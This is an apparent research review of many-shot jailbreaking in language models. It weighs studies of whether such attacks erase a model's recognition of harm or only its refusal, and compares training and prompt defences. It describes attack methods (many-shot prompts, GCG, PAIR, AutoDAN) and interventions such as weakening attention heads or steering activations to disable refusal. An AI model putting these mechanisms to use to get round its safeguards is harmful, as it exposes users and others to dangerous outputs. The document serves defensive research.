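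The researchers also told the models to consider whether a request was unsafe before answering it. On a scale from 1 to 5, this reduced the harmfulness of the answers as follows:

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 5.0 → 1.0 | 5.0 → 2.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.8 → 4.1 | 4.9 → 2.5 |

Kabir and Tiganj call the reminder's effect on the fine-tuned models "negligible" and attribute this to a loss of harm recognition. That explanation fits Qwen but not Llama, where the reminder worked slightly better after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning. A model's response to a reminder is therefore not a reliable sign that its judgments of harm are intact.

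Verdict questions also have problems. Kabir and Tiganj asked only about harmful requests, so a model that gave every request a high rating would have appeared to recognize harm perfectly. The letter format may also matter, since *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) argues that requiring a one-letter answer by itself weakens refusal. Weaker refusal could help isolate the verdict, but it also means the model isn't in the same state as when it answers the request normally. The question may also prompt a judgment the model wouldn't otherwise have made.

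### When a signal counts as recognition

How distinct the harm and refusal directions are depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* finds that they are most alike around layer 12 and most distinct between layers 20 and 28. Zhao and colleagues' steering worked best at layers 9 and 11 of the closely related Llama-3-8B, near where *HARC* finds the most overlap. *HARC* selects its layers with a formula that favors separation, so the clean separation at those layers is partly a result of the selection. But its attack patterns held over a broad range of layers.

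The low cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions is weaker evidence for separate signals than it looks. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured how many dimensions the activations effectively use at the token where the model commits to an answer. It was about 8 to 15 in four models, while at ordinary text tokens it was more than 30 in three of them. A direction from such a narrow space will tend to be nearly at right angles to one from the user's text, whatever the two represent. The case for separate signals therefore rests mainly on the clustering and steering results.

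Reblitz-Richardson adds some causal evidence. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3-7B cut its refusal rate from 25% to zero, while its score on moral judgments changed by only two percentage points. Swapping parts of the activations between matched requests suggested that refusal depends on a narrow harm signal in OLMo but on broader moral content in Llama-3.1-8B. If so, a harmfulness direction may capture most of what refusal depends on in one model and only part of it in another.

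Refusal may also depend on more than a single direction. In the replication by *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), steering against the refusal direction still left 20% of harmful requests refused, down from 68%. When Arditi and colleagues edited the direction out of Llama-2-7B, the model complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without its standard system message but only 22.6% with it. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal, along with nonlinear effects. Harm recognition could also involve many directions, so a fall along one wouldn't prove that the model had stopped recognizing harm.

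Most of the evidence for a separate harmfulness direction comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *HARC* extends its analysis to models with 70 and 72 billion, but none of these studies measures the signals inside a closed commercial model.

Even a clear reading shows only that information about harm is present, and the model may not use it. Steering is better evidence because it shows that changing the signal changes the model's verdict. However, a large artificial change can put the model into a state that no real prompt would produce.

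A low harm score is also ambiguous, because the model may not have recognized the harm or the score may have missed it. Zhao and colleagues tested their score on a public set of unsafe texts. Most of these were not clear instructions, unlike the prompts used to build the original clusters. On Qwen2, the score identified only 20% to 51% of the texts, depending on the category. After the researchers added a few examples from each category to the harmful cluster, it identified 83% to 95%, which shows that the activations already contained information that the original clusters had mostly missed.

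Many-shot prompts can lead to the same error, since hundreds of dialogues could shift every activation away from those produced by the short prompts that researchers used to find the direction. A useful control is to end the same long prompt with a harmless request. If harmful and harmless requests remain as far apart along that direction as they were without the dialogues, the model still distinguishes them, even if both readings have fallen.

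## What internal readings show under many-shot prompts

Two studies from 2026 took internal readings from models during many-shot attacks, and their results seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues found that a model's internal representation of a harmful request becomes more like that of a harmless one as shots are added. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found that parts of a model that are active for harmful requests stay active even when a jailbreak succeeds.

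Neither study separated refusal from harm recognition, and both probably measured something closer to refusal. Their differing results therefore don't establish whether many-shot prompts remove harm recognition or leave it intact.

### A steady drift toward harmless requests

Chen and colleagues put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful dialogues before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activation at the prompt's final token in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which activations varied most across ordinary harmful and harmless prompts without any dialogues. They then plotted the many-shot activations along two of these directions.

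With one shot, the activations lay mostly among those of the harmful prompts. With 16 shots, they formed a separate cluster entirely on the harmless side. In both models, the clusters for 2, 4 and 8 shots fell between these two in order. This ordering is good evidence of a cumulative effect, because a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce it twice.

The paper calls the drift "near-linear" and concludes that every shot adds a small, consistent displacement. But a path across the map can be straight even if its steps are unequal. If every shot had the same effect, more than half of the movement between 1 and 16 shots would come after the eighth. If the five clusters were evenly spaced instead, each doubling of the number of shots would have the same effect, so each additional shot would add less. The paper doesn't give the distances between clusters, so it's unclear which pattern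 is closer to the truth.

The paper also uses several names for the region where the request starts, including "harmful", "safety-aligned" and "refusal-associated". If a request leaves a harmful region, the model apparently no longer represents it as harmful, while leaving a refusal region may mean only that the model will now answer it.

### Why the final token may record refusal

The final token of a chat prompt normally comes just before the answer. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at this token cluster mainly by whether the model refuses the request. They point out that a jailbroken request may resemble a harmless one there only because the model accepts both.

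In their tests, the cosine similarity with the refusal direction averaged 0.57 for refused requests and −0.14 for accepted ones. This similarity should therefore fall sharply at the last prompt token when a request goes from refused to accepted, even if the model's judgment of the request's harmfulness stays the same.

Chen and colleagues don't state which layer they read or whether they kept the chat template's closing tokens. If they left those tokens out, they were reading the last instruction token, and the drift would be much better evidence that harm recognition changed.

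Their axes, like the refusal direction, come from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, so they could represent harm, refusal or both. Because PCA finds the directions of greatest variation without using the labels, the axes could also reflect differences in topic or wording.

A map with two axes also leaves out most of the activation. Suppose an activation had three numbers, with harmless prompts at (−5, 0, 0) and harmful ones at (5, 0, 0). A map of the first two numbers would put a many-shot prompt at (−5, 0, 20) on the same point as the harmless prompts, even though the third number could be a strong sign that the request is harmful.

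### Other explanations for the drift

The drift seems to come before the change in the model's behaviour, at least in Qwen. By 16 shots, the activations were entirely on the harmless side. Yet at 32 shots, the attack succeeded on only 39.5% of HarmBench requests according to the paper's main results, and its discussion of longer prompts implies a rate of 22.0%. The map follows a fixed request, which may have been easier to jailbreak than most. If it wasn't, the drift must include something that changes before the model starts to comply.

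One possible explanation is the format of the answers. Every harmful question in the examples began with "How can I", and every answer was a bulleted list. After 16 such dialogues, the activation at the last prompt token, just before the model starts its reply, probably reflects the expectation of a list, whether or not the model recognizes the request as harmful. Helpful answers often contain lists and refusals rarely do, so this expectation alone could move the activation toward those of the harmless prompts. Dai and Patel found that Llama-3.1-8B could copy the format of example answers while still refusing.

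Chen and colleagues do not report two controls that would help here. The first would put harmless dialogues in the same format before the harmful request, to measure how much of the drift comes from format and length. The second would put the harmful dialogues before a harmless request, to test whether the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrinks. Suppose that, without dialogues, harmful requests score 5 on the main axis and harmless ones −5, and that 16 harmful dialogues move the harmful request to −3. If the same dialogues move a harmless request to −13, the gap is still 10, and the model distinguishes the two as well as before. If the harmless request stays at −5, the gap has shrunk to 2.

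Results from real fine-tuning also fit poorly with their theory that many-shot prompts act like temporary fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning on harmful examples had little effect on either the refusal representation or the harm score. The fine-tuned models therefore became compliant but showed little of the drift that Chen and colleagues observed. The studies used different models and measures, so this doesn't refute the theory, but it suggests that prompting and fine-tuning can produce compliance in different ways.

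### Suppressed and persistent attention heads

Yin and colleagues looked at individual attention heads instead of the whole activation. They computed a refusal direction in a middle layer, then worked backward through the model to find how much each head could contribute to it. They scored each head on harmless requests, on harmful requests the model refused, and on successful jailbreaks of the same harmful requests.

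The jailbreaks included many-shot prompts, the request-rewriting attack PAIR, and two methods that search automatically for effective wording, GCG and AutoDAN. The researchers kept a pair of prompts, one plain request and its jailbroken version, only if the model refused the first and answered the second. About 10,000 attempts yielded 378 pairs for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B.

To compare a head's scores on two kinds of prompt, they measured how much the distributions overlap:

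$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(x),\,p_2(x)\big)\,dx$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two distributions of scores. The overlap is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share no values. For example, if one set of scores is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the other evenly from 6 to 16, the overlap is 0.4.

The researchers kept the heads whose scores for harmful and harmless requests overlapped by less than 0.5. They then compared the plain harmful requests with the jailbroken versions. If the overlap was above 0.5, they counted the head as stable. Otherwise, they classed it as suppressed if the jailbreak lowered its average score and strengthened if it raised it. (The paper calls these "adversarially compromised" and "safety-aligned" heads.)

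They repeated the analysis on Llama-3-70B as a preliminary check, although only 40 pairs met their conditions.

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful pairs | 378 | 176 | 40 |
| Heads examined | 480 | 416 | 1,728 |
| Stable heads | 43 | 80 | 200 |
| Suppressed heads | 20 | 21 | 62 |
| Strengthened heads | 19 | 17 | 83 |

In all three models, most of the heads that responded differently to harmful and harmless requests were stable or strengthened under the jailbreaks. The suppressed heads were mainly in the earliest layers and the strengthened ones in the middle layers.

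The counts depend heavily on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.4 instead of 0.5, Llama-3-8B has 7 suppressed heads, and with 0.6 it has 45. The paper describes its classification as stable over this range, which is fair for the rough balance between suppressed and strengthened heads but not for their counts.

### The test of cause and effect

To test whether the suppressed heads matter for refusal, Yin and colleagues weakened their contribution while the models read plain harmful requests. Compliance rose from about zero to 99.5% in Llama-3-8B and 83.7% in Llama-2-7B. Weakening the same number of randomly chosen heads raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%. The models' answers stayed coherent, so general damage probably doesn't explain the rise.

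This is strong evidence that weakening a small part of the model is enough to disable refusal. The researchers don't claim that real jailbreaks work only this way. The random heads are also a fairly weak control, because many of them may have little to do with refusal. A stricter test would weaken an equal number of stable heads. If that also produced compliance, the suppressed heads would be special only in that jailbreaks affect them.

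The experiment measured only whether the models complied, so it can't show whether they still recognized the requests as harmful. In one printed example, Llama-3-8B agreed to write a script that creates social-media accounts in bulk, then added that nobody should use it without permission. This suggests that the model still recognized some harm, but models learn to add such warnings to many kinds of answer, so it may be little more than a stock phrase.

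### What the persistent heads respond to

Yin and colleagues call the activity that persists during a jailbreak "Robust Harmful Features" and interpret it as a representation of harmful meaning that the attack does not erase. But each attention head's score measures its contribution to a refusal direction, which they found with the method of Arditi and colleagues. A persistent score could therefore mean that part of the model still promotes refusal, whether or not the model separately represents the request as harmful.

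Yin and colleagues took their readings at what they call the "end-of-instruction" position. This could mean the last token of the instruction, but Arditi and colleagues read the template's closing tokens, where refusal is clearest. If Yin and colleagues also followed them in this, both the direction and the position of the reading favour detecting refusal over recognition of harm.

The paper's analysis of individual tokens raises a further doubt. Each head divides its attention among the tokens in the prompt, so the researchers could split its score into one contribution per token:

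$$z_k = A_k \cdot \frac{s_k - \mu}{\sigma}$$

$A_k$ is the share of attention that token $k$ receives, and $s_k$ is that token's component along the head's refusal direction. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from harmless prompts. The researchers summed the contributions from the harmful request and from the text the attack added separately.

The request itself contributed little to either kind of head, with medians within 0.15 of zero. The attack text contributed a median of about −1.5 to the suppressed heads and +1.5 to the strengthened ones. So the strengthened heads are active mainly because of the attack's wording. They may respond to signs of an attack, or to strange text in general, rather than to the harmfulness of the request.

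In a many-shot prompt, the added text consists of harmful dialogues, so an attention head that responds to harmful content anywhere in the prompt would stay active even if the target request were about cooking. Researchers could treat this activity as evidence that the model recognizes harm in the target request only if they showed that the activity falls when they replace the target with a harmless one.

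A long prompt can also shrink the target request's contribution to an attention head's output without any change in harm recognition. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 20-token request would receive all of it in a 20-token prompt but only 1% in a 2,000-token prompt. Real heads don't attend evenly, so the effect may be much smaller. But a model could represent the harm clearly at the last instruction token even if a head's output at the end of the prompt contained little trace of the request.

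### How much activity survives

Yin and colleagues averaged the absolute activation of the heads in the middle layers to measure how much activity remains under attack. They then weakened the strengthened heads to test whether those heads sustain that activity.

| Model | Harmful request alone | Successful jailbreak | Jailbreak with strengthened heads weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.397 | 0.222 | 0.181 |
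| Llama-3-8B | 0.0086 | 0.0062 | 0.0053 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.0045 | 0.0040 | 0.0034 |

The jailbreaks reduced the average by 44% in Llama-2-7B, 28% in Llama-3-8B and 11% in Llama-3-70B. Weakening the strengthened heads reduced it by a further 14% to 18%. Most of the activity remained, so other heads must sustain much of it, though the paper calls the reduction substantial.

Absolute values also don't show whether a head supports or opposes refusal. Two heads with activations of 4 and −4 have the same average absolute activation as two heads with activations of 4 and 4, but the effects of the first pair cancel out. The researchers found that jailbreaks pushed some heads strongly positive and others strongly negative, so some of the surviving activity could oppose refusal.

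The comparison also lacks a figure for harmless requests. In Llama-2-7B, a reading of 0.222 under attack would show that much of the response to harm had survived if harmless requests averaged 0.05, but almost none of it if they averaged 0.20. An average of signed activations, with harmless requests as a baseline, would be much more informative.

### Many-shot prompts in the pooled results

Yin and colleagues don't report separate results for many-shot prompts in the main text or the appendices. They also don't state how many of the successful pairs used many-shot prompts or how many shots those prompts contained. If nearly all the successes came from the other attacks, the overall results could look the same even if many-shot prompts had a very different effect.

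The many-shot prompts were probably also short. Wei and colleagues could fit only ten shots into Llama-2's context window, and Llama-3-8B's window is about twice as long, at 8,000 tokens. With examples of ordinary length, neither window could hold the hundreds of shots that made the original attack so effective on Claude 2.0.

The sample also contains only successful attacks, so it can't show whether the suppression of some heads distinguishes successful attacks from failed ones. The same heads may be suppressed whenever a prompt contains attack text, even if the model then refuses. Researchers could test this for many-shot prompts by comparing requests that the model answers after 16 shots with requests that it still refuses after the same 16 shots.

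The analysis also covers only attention heads. The rest of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the activation at each token separately. By the paper's estimate, MLPs hold 60% to 70% of a model's parameters, so a model could store or process much of its judgment of harm there.

### How both findings could be true

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Chen and colleagues measured a whole activation, which sums the outputs of many heads and other components, while Yin and colleagues measured the heads separately. The whole activation can move toward acceptance even when many of its components still push it toward refusal.

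Suppose three heads contribute 3, 3 and 2 to a refusal signal, and the model refuses when the total is above 5. A plain harmful request gives a total of 8, so the model refuses. If a jailbreak changes the contributions to −4, 3 and 3, the total falls to 2 and the model complies. A map of the total would show the request moving toward the harmless side, and a study of the heads would show one suppressed, one unchanged and one strengthened, but neither would establish whether the model recognized the harm.

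This explanation is plausible, but no one has tested it on a single set of many-shot prompts. Chen and colleagues used newer versions of Llama and Qwen, while Yin and colleagues used older Llama models and pooled several attacks. A fairly easy test would be to add up the head scores on Chen and colleagues' prompts and check whether a few suppressed heads account for the drift.

Both results are compatible with the examples weakening only refusal and with a loss of harm recognition. If the examples weaken only refusal, we would expect the drift at the final token as the model becomes willing to answer, and the suppressed heads could be the cause. If the model instead stops judging the request harmful, that could lower the refusal signal, while the strengthened heads could be responding only to the attack text.

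### The measurement that is missing

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues measured the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token as the number of shots increased. Zhao and colleagues did measure harm separately from refusal, as did *HARC*, but both tested other kinds of jailbreak. These studies therefore do not directly show whether many-shot prompts change harm recognition.

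Anthropic's experiment with invented speaker tags, such as "banana" and "orange", shows how researchers could fill this gap. As the model worked out the new tags, the team took readings along the user-to-assistant direction at layer 27 of 60 and averaged them over 100 test conversations.

The same readings at the ordinary tags hardly changed as the conversation went on, which suggests that the direction kept its meaning in a longer context and that the changes at the invented tags were real. The experiment also shows that a few exchanges can change what a word represents inside a model. That makes a change in the representation of harm more plausible, although "banana" has no established role as a speaker, whereas a model learns a great deal about harmful requests in training.

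Researchers could extract a harmfulness direction from short prompts and measure it at the last token of every request in a many-shot prompt. Later tokens don't affect earlier activations, so the reading at the tenth request reflects only that request and the nine dialogues before it. A single prompt would therefore give a reading for every number of shots, as it does for negative log-likelihood. They could measure refusal the same way, at the template token just before each answer.

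The control prompts, which end in a harmless request, would have to vary in length and contain only harmful dialogues before that request, because Dai and Patel found that harmless dialogues can make a model less compliant. If the gap between harmful and harmless final requests stayed the same while the refusal signal fell, the examples would be weakening refusal but not harm recognition. If the gap closed before the refusal signal began to fall, the better explanation would be that the examples had changed the model's judgment of harm.

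## What training against many-shot prompts changes

Training a model on many-shot prompts is a defence, but it also tests what the examples do. Researchers can fit the power law before and after the training to see whether its starting point or its slope has changed. If only the starting point has risen, the model is less likely to give a harmful answer at first, but adding examples still raises that likelihood as strongly as before. If the slope has flattened, adding examples no longer makes a harmful answer much more likely.

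The two main attempts to train models against many-shot prompts got different results. Anil and colleagues at Anthropic could only change their Claude models' initial susceptibility, not how fast it rose as prompts included more examples. Ackerman and Panickssery flattened that rise in Llama-3.1-8B.

### How many shots an attack needs

Suppose an attack starts to work when the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the harmful answer falls to a threshold $T$. If the power law has no floor, then $T = C\,n^{-\alpha}$, and solving for the number of shots gives

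$$n = \left(\frac{C}{T}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

If the curve has a floor $K$ below the threshold, $T - K$ takes the place of $T$. The earlier invented example had $C = 20$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and no floor, and its NLL reached 1.25 at 256 shots. For a doubled $C$ or a halved $\alpha$, the formula gives the same numbers as before. It also covers a higher floor and a flat slope:

| Change | Calculation | Shots needed |
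|---|---|---|
| None | $(20/1.25)^2 = 16^2$ | 256 |
| Double $C$ | $(40/1.25)^2 = 32^2$ | 1,024 |
| Raise $K$ from 0 to 1 | $(20/0.25)^2 = 80^2$ | 6,400 |
| Halve $\alpha$ | $(20/1.25)^4 = 16^4$ | 65,536 |
| Reduce $\alpha$ to zero | The NLL stays at 20 | No number is enough |

Raising the starting point $C$ increases the required number of shots more when the slope $\alpha$ is shallow, because multiplying $C$ by $r$ multiplies the number of shots by $r^{1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a 10% rise in $C$ adds only 21% to the number of shots. Claude 2.0's exponent on harmful requests was probably no more than about 0.08, if its curve had no floor. At 0.08, the same 10% rise would more than triple the number of shots.

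So training that moves only the intercept could still protect a model with a limited context window, as Anthropic's paper acknowledges. But other jailbreaks can weaken this protection by lowering the intercept again, and a shallow slope magnifies that effect too.

### A higher start with the same slope

The Anthropic team first followed the curve through ordinary alignment training, with no many-shot prompts in the data. They measured insults during supervised fine-tuning, and both insults and deception requests during reinforcement learning. As training went on, the harmful answers became less likely at the start of the curve, but each further example had about as much effect as before. (One caption in the paper has the intercept falling, which seems to be a slip, since the same sentence describes harmful behaviour becoming less likely.)

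Reinforcement learning can also raise the NLL for a reason unrelated to safety. If it makes a model concentrate its probability on fewer answers, any unusual answer becomes less likely, harmful or not. The researchers checked this by varying Claude 2.0's temperature, since a higher temperature spreads probability more widely. The best temperature lowered the NLL of insults by much less than training had raised it, so this concentration explains little of the rise.

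The researchers then trained the model against the attack itself, using prompts with 1 to 10 shots in which the example questions, the example answers and the target question could each be harmful or benign. In all eight combinations, the model learned to give the target question a benign answer. Some prompts put a benign question after harmful examples, which should have discouraged the model from refusing every question that follows harmful ones.

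On test prompts with up to 30 shots, the intercept had risen again, but the slope had hardly changed for examples with harmful answers. For examples with benign answers, the slope had gone to zero, so adding more of them no longer made a benign answer more likely.

Reinforcement learning on many-shot prompts gave a similar result for harmful answers. The team started with a smaller Claude 2.0 model that hadn't yet had reinforcement learning and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot prompts of up to 10 shots. A second model scored the replies and penalized harmful ones. The intercept rose and the slope stayed the same, even when many-shot prompts made up as much as half of the training mix. The floor $K$ didn't change noticeably in any of these experiments.

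Benign answers also became less likely during this reinforcement learning, probably because the model's own answers had moved away from the wording of the test answers. The NLL's dependence on wording may also explain the zero slope after supervised training. By then the model had learned what the benign answers looked like, so adding benign examples to the prompt didn't help it predict them. Harmful examples could still help it predict the length, format and tone of harmful answers, which it hadn't been trained on.

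The slope on harmful answers may therefore overstate how vulnerable the trained models were. The plotted NLLs after supervised training were roughly 250 to 310, so high that the model's willingness to comply can explain little of them. Some of the remaining slope could come from the model learning the style of the answers, while compliance rose less than the slope suggests or not at all. Anthropic reported NLLs for these models but not how often they complied, which would have shown whether compliance rose.

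### A flatter slope in Llama

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Each many-shot prompt contained either 8 to 49 harmful dialogues or 8 to 65 dialogues in which the assistant insulted the user, and always ended with an appropriate reply. Half of the prompts used the model's standard role tags, while the other half put the whole fabricated conversation inside a single user message with invented tags.

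The researchers mixed ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles into the training data to preserve the model's other abilities. They trained the model only on the final reply in each many-shot prompt, not on the harmful answers before it.

They then tested prompts with up to 48 shots and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judge 100 replies per test set. The table gives both judges' results for the longest prompts with standard tags. A negative slope means harmful answers still become more likely as the number of shots increases.

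| Test set | Appropriate replies before training | Appropriate replies after training | Slope after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as the training data | 54–56% | 98% | −0.011 |
| Harmful questions, second source | 71% | 99% | +0.010 |
| Harmful questions, third source (28 shots) | 78–79% | 96% | +0.002 |
| Insults | 3–4% | 97–100% | +0.001 |

The second and third sources supplied no training data, so the improvement extended beyond the kinds of question the model was trained on. The slope on the second source was positive, meaning that harmful answers became less likely as the examples accumulated. The model may have started to treat a run of harmful dialogues as a reason for caution.

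The judged replies are more direct evidence than the NLL alone. The trained model almost never gave a harmful answer, whatever it had learned about the style of such answers.

The side effects were mostly mild. On OR-Bench, the trained model refused fewer of 200 harmless but alarming-sounding requests than the original did, and at least as many of 200 toxic ones. It also matched the original on a parity task, which requires inferring a rule from up to 64 examples of strings of ones and zeros relabelled as "odds" and "evens". This suggests that the training preserved in-context learning, although the training data included number puzzles that may have helped with this particular skill.

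The clearest drawback was in style. When the judges compared replies at the end of long, benign conversations, they preferred the original model's 52% to 59% of the time and the trained model's 18% to 23%. The trained model explained less and used fewer lists. The researchers suspect that more varied harmless conversations in the training data would reduce the difference.

An experiment in the paper's appendix shows how a flat slope can mislead. In it, Ackerman and Panickssery also trained the model to predict some of the fabricated assistant replies, hoping to help it distinguish real turns from fake ones. This flattened the slopes very effectively, but they abandoned it because the model might have been learning the harmful behaviour. A model already trained to write harmful answers has less to learn about them from the prompt, so its slope could be flat even if it had become more dangerous.

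### Why the two studies disagree

The amount of training doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic's supervised run used up to about 1.07 billion tokens, going by the chart labels. Ackerman and Panickssery used 4,000 examples of no more than 8,192 tokens each, for a total of at most 33 million tokens.

The number of shots in training probably matters more. Anthropic's team trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30, so much of the test lay outside the training range. Ackerman and Panickssery's training prompts were as long as the longest ones they tested. But this can't be the whole explanation. If the Claude model had only learned to resist attacks of up to 10 shots, its curve should have been flat to about 10 shots and then started to fall, but the paper doesn't report this pattern.

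Ackerman and Panickssery write that when they left out the training examples with invented role tags, the fine-tuned model didn't generalize beyond its training set. This is plausible, because a model that sees fabricated dialogues in many formats can't learn to resist only one of them. However, the paper doesn't report results for a model trained without those examples, so readers can't judge how much difference they made.

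The models also differed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already finished its safety training, and Meta may have trained it specifically against many-shot prompts. The Claude model in the reinforcement learning experiment had not yet had its safety training. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from examples, so their slopes may be harder to flatten.

Ordinary training may also affect more than the intercept. In Dai and Patel's tests, harmless examples no longer raised OLMo's compliance after preference optimization. GPT-OSS-20B's low compliance at up to 128 examples is harder to interpret because either a high intercept or a flat slope could produce it.

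To distinguish between the main explanations, researchers could train copies of one model on prompts of up to 10 or up to 50 shots, with and without invented tags, and test them all at the same prompt lengths.

### Whether the flat slope would last

It's also unclear whether the slope would stay flat with longer prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery stopped at 48 shots because they took Llama-3.1-8B's context window to be 8,192 tokens. Meta's model card, reproduced on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, lists 128,000 tokens for that model, about 16 times more. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also gives a window of up to 128,000 tokens for the largest model.

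The smaller number may have come from a software default. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 8B Instruct*, a packaged version of the model, uses a window of 8,192 tokens unless the user changes it. Another possibility is that the researchers confused the model with the earlier Llama-3-8B, which had a window of about that size.

On harmful questions from the training source, the trained model's curve still sloped slightly downward. The paper projects that jailbreaks would begin at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, and describes this as four times the model's context window. It is actually a quarter of the window, so the results are less reassuring than the paper suggests.

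The projection is also sensitive to the slope. At 48 shots, the logarithm of the trained model's NLL was 0.03. If that logarithm falls by 0.011 with each doubling of the shots, which is how the paper's projection seems to work, it reaches zero (an NLL of 1.0) at about 320 shots. The slope's confidence interval gives a range of about 240 to 480 shots.

An NLL of 1.0 is also not a reliable threshold for jailbreaks. When the attack used invented tags, the untrained model's NLL was slightly below 1.0 at 48 shots, yet both judges rated 99% of its replies appropriate. The trained model might therefore resist more shots than the paper projects, or fail at fewer. Testing it on a few hundred shots would be much more informative than extrapolating the line.

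### Training the internal signals directly

The training in both studies targeted the model's replies, without specifying what should change inside the model. *HARC* describes a method that targets the internal signals for harm and refusal. On a harmful prompt, part of its training loss is

$$L = \max(0,\,m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\,m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine similarity between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the similarity between the activation at one of the template's closing tokens and the refusal direction. The margin $m$ is 0.5. If a jailbreak left $p_{\text{harm}}$ at 0.6 but $p_{\text{ref}}$ at 0.1, the first term would be zero and the second 0.4, so training would raise $p_{\text{ref}}$.

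On harmless prompts, the loss penalizes positive values of either signal. The method applies the same idea to the first 32 tokens of the answer. Two other terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

The harmfulness of Llama-3.1-8B's replies, averaged over four attacks, fell from 0.43 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also refused fewer safe requests on XSTest, down from 10.9% to 3.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same refusals reduced harmfulness to 0.16 but raised refusals of safe requests to 23.9%. *HARC* concludes that a model fine-tuned this way learns to refuse more often without learning to refuse accurately.

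None of the four attacks was many-shot jailbreaking, which the paper mentions only as related work. A many-shot test could be useful. If the examples weaken only refusal, the harm signal should remain and the trained model should be able to act on it. If they also suppress the harm signal, the method should help less. This is roughly what happened with CodeAttack, which suppresses both the refusal and harm signals in the prompt. Llama's harmfulness score under that attack fell only from 0.35 to 0.29.

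A success would be harder to interpret, because training could have strengthened the model's harm signal, its refusal signal or both. The loss adds its two terms together, so it raises each signal separately and doesn't specifically penalize a gap between them. Training did change the harm signal for PAIR, whose rewritten requests moved toward the region of plain harmful ones.

### Distrust of fabricated replies

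Training could stop a model from learning harmful compliance from the prompt without making it better at judging harm. The model might only have learned to disregard assistant turns it didn't write. In the Bayesian account, those turns would no longer be evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking, so adding more would have no effect.

The insult results support this explanation. The training almost eliminated the insults, even though the questions in that set are harmless, so better recognition of harmful requests can't have helped. Learning not to continue a pattern of badly behaved assistant turns would by itself reduce both insults and compliance with harmful requests.

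The model might have learned to ignore all earlier assistant turns. The parity task doesn't rule this out if its examples were inside the user's message, as the number puzzles in training were. A better test would give the fabricated assistant turns a harmless quirk, such as ending every answer with a rhyme. If the trained model copied the rhyming but not the harmful answers, it would be responding to what the turns contain.

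Ackerman and Panickssery also tried to change the model's representation of who had written the text by adding directions to its activations. They had associated these directions with recognizing its own writing or with the difference between user and assistant. Each intervention was either too weak to stop the attack or strong enough to disrupt ordinary in-context learning too. This is slight evidence against an explanation based on authorship, but the directions may not have captured what the model uses to tell the speakers apart.

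There is some evidence that the trained model has become somewhat better at deciding which requests to refuse. On OR-Bench, it mistakenly refused fewer harmless requests, while its refusals of toxic requests did not drop. Its refusals of harmful requests sent alone barely changed, but this is less informative because they were already at 92% to 99% and had little room to improve. The OR-Bench prompts contained no fabricated dialogues, so they don't show how the model judges a request after 48 harmful examples.

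The missing behavioural test would put a harmless question at the end of a long run of harmful requests and answers. It would distinguish a model that judges the final question, and so answers it, from one that has learned to refuse whatever follows a suspicious conversation. Anthropic's team trained on such prompts but reported no tests on them, and Ackerman and Panickssery always drew the final question from the same set as the examples.

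Even so, the Llama result is modest evidence that the original model could still recognize harm during the attack. A fairly small amount of training restored refusals to harmful questions from sources the model hadn't trained on. This is easier to explain if the model could already tell that the requests were harmful and only had to learn to act on it. But the training could also have stopped the examples from changing the model's judgment. Researchers could check by measuring the harmfulness direction in the original and retrained models as the number of shots increases. If the readings matched but the refusal rates differed, the training would have changed only how the model acts on its judgment.

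## What warnings, safety examples and internal monitors reveal

Developers can also defend a model without training it, by adding or removing prompt text or by reading the model's activations. These defences don't change the weights, so whatever restores refusal was either still in the model or supplied by the defence.

One way to tell whether a defence relies on the model's recognition of harm or only triggers refusal is to check whether the model also refuses harmless requests. If a general reminder makes a model refuse harmful requests but still answer harmless ones, the model must be telling them apart itself, because the reminder doesn't describe either kind. If the model refuses everything, the reminder may only have triggered refusal. The fairest test would put both kinds of request after the same harmful dialogues, but neither Anthropic nor Chen and colleagues reported one for their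 defences.

### Refusals and warnings around a 205-shot prompt

Anthropic's researchers tried two additions to many-shot prompts for Claude 2.0. One was the In-Context Defense, which Wei and colleagues had proposed alongside their few-shot attack. The team recorded Claude 2.0 refusing 20 harmful questions, checked the refusals by hand and put these exchanges before the harmful dialogues. The other was a written warning, with a paragraph before the dialogues and a one-line reminder after the target request.

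At 205 shots, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with no defence, 54% with the refusals and 2% with the warning. The pattern was similar for shorter prompts. According to the paper's main text, the test questions came from the deception category, but according to its appendix, they were 256 questions from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right, because the 61% is closer to the attack's average success rate against Claude 2.0 across the four categories (59%) than to its rate on deception (73%), both measured at 205 shots.

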